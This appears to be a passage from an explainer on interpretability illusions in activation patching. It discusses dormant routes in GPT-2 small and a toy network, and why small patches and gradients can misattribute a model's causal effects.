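An effect through a dormant route may still be informative. In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, quoted by Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu and colleagues argue that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". A route that is dormant on the tested inputs might be active on a different prompt.

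This is a good argument about the components after the patch. The MLP experiment in GPT-2 small shows that later computation responds to a signal about the order of the names, whatever its source. But it doesn't show that the MLP sends that signal, and the result with random weights makes that claim hard to defend. An ordinary prompt on which the MLP sends the signal would support the claim. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs can activate the pathways that their learned directions activated.

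Showing that an intervention works may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but the distinction can still matter for safety. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit might suppress a harmful behaviour through a route the network does not normally use, while leaving intact the route that normally produces it.

### Is a small perturbation safe?

Smaller patches avoid some of these problems. Adding 0.1 to the attention score in the example raises the weight only from 1% to 1.1%, and a small enough patch does not switch on neuron 3.

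Shrinking the patch does not prevent the misleading effect in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. A patch a thousandth of the size produces a thousandth of the effect, still entirely through the dormant second number. The part of the patch that points away from the natural states is also about 87% of the patch's length at every size.

Even the gradient includes the dormant route. In this network the gradient is (0, 2, 1), so the second number, which the network never uses, appears to matter twice as much as the third, which carries the answer. Multiplying the gradient by the natural difference, (1, 0, 1), gives contributions of 0, 0 and 1, which correctly assigns the whole effect to the third number. Changes along the misleading direction fail at any size because they move the second number, which the inputs never change.
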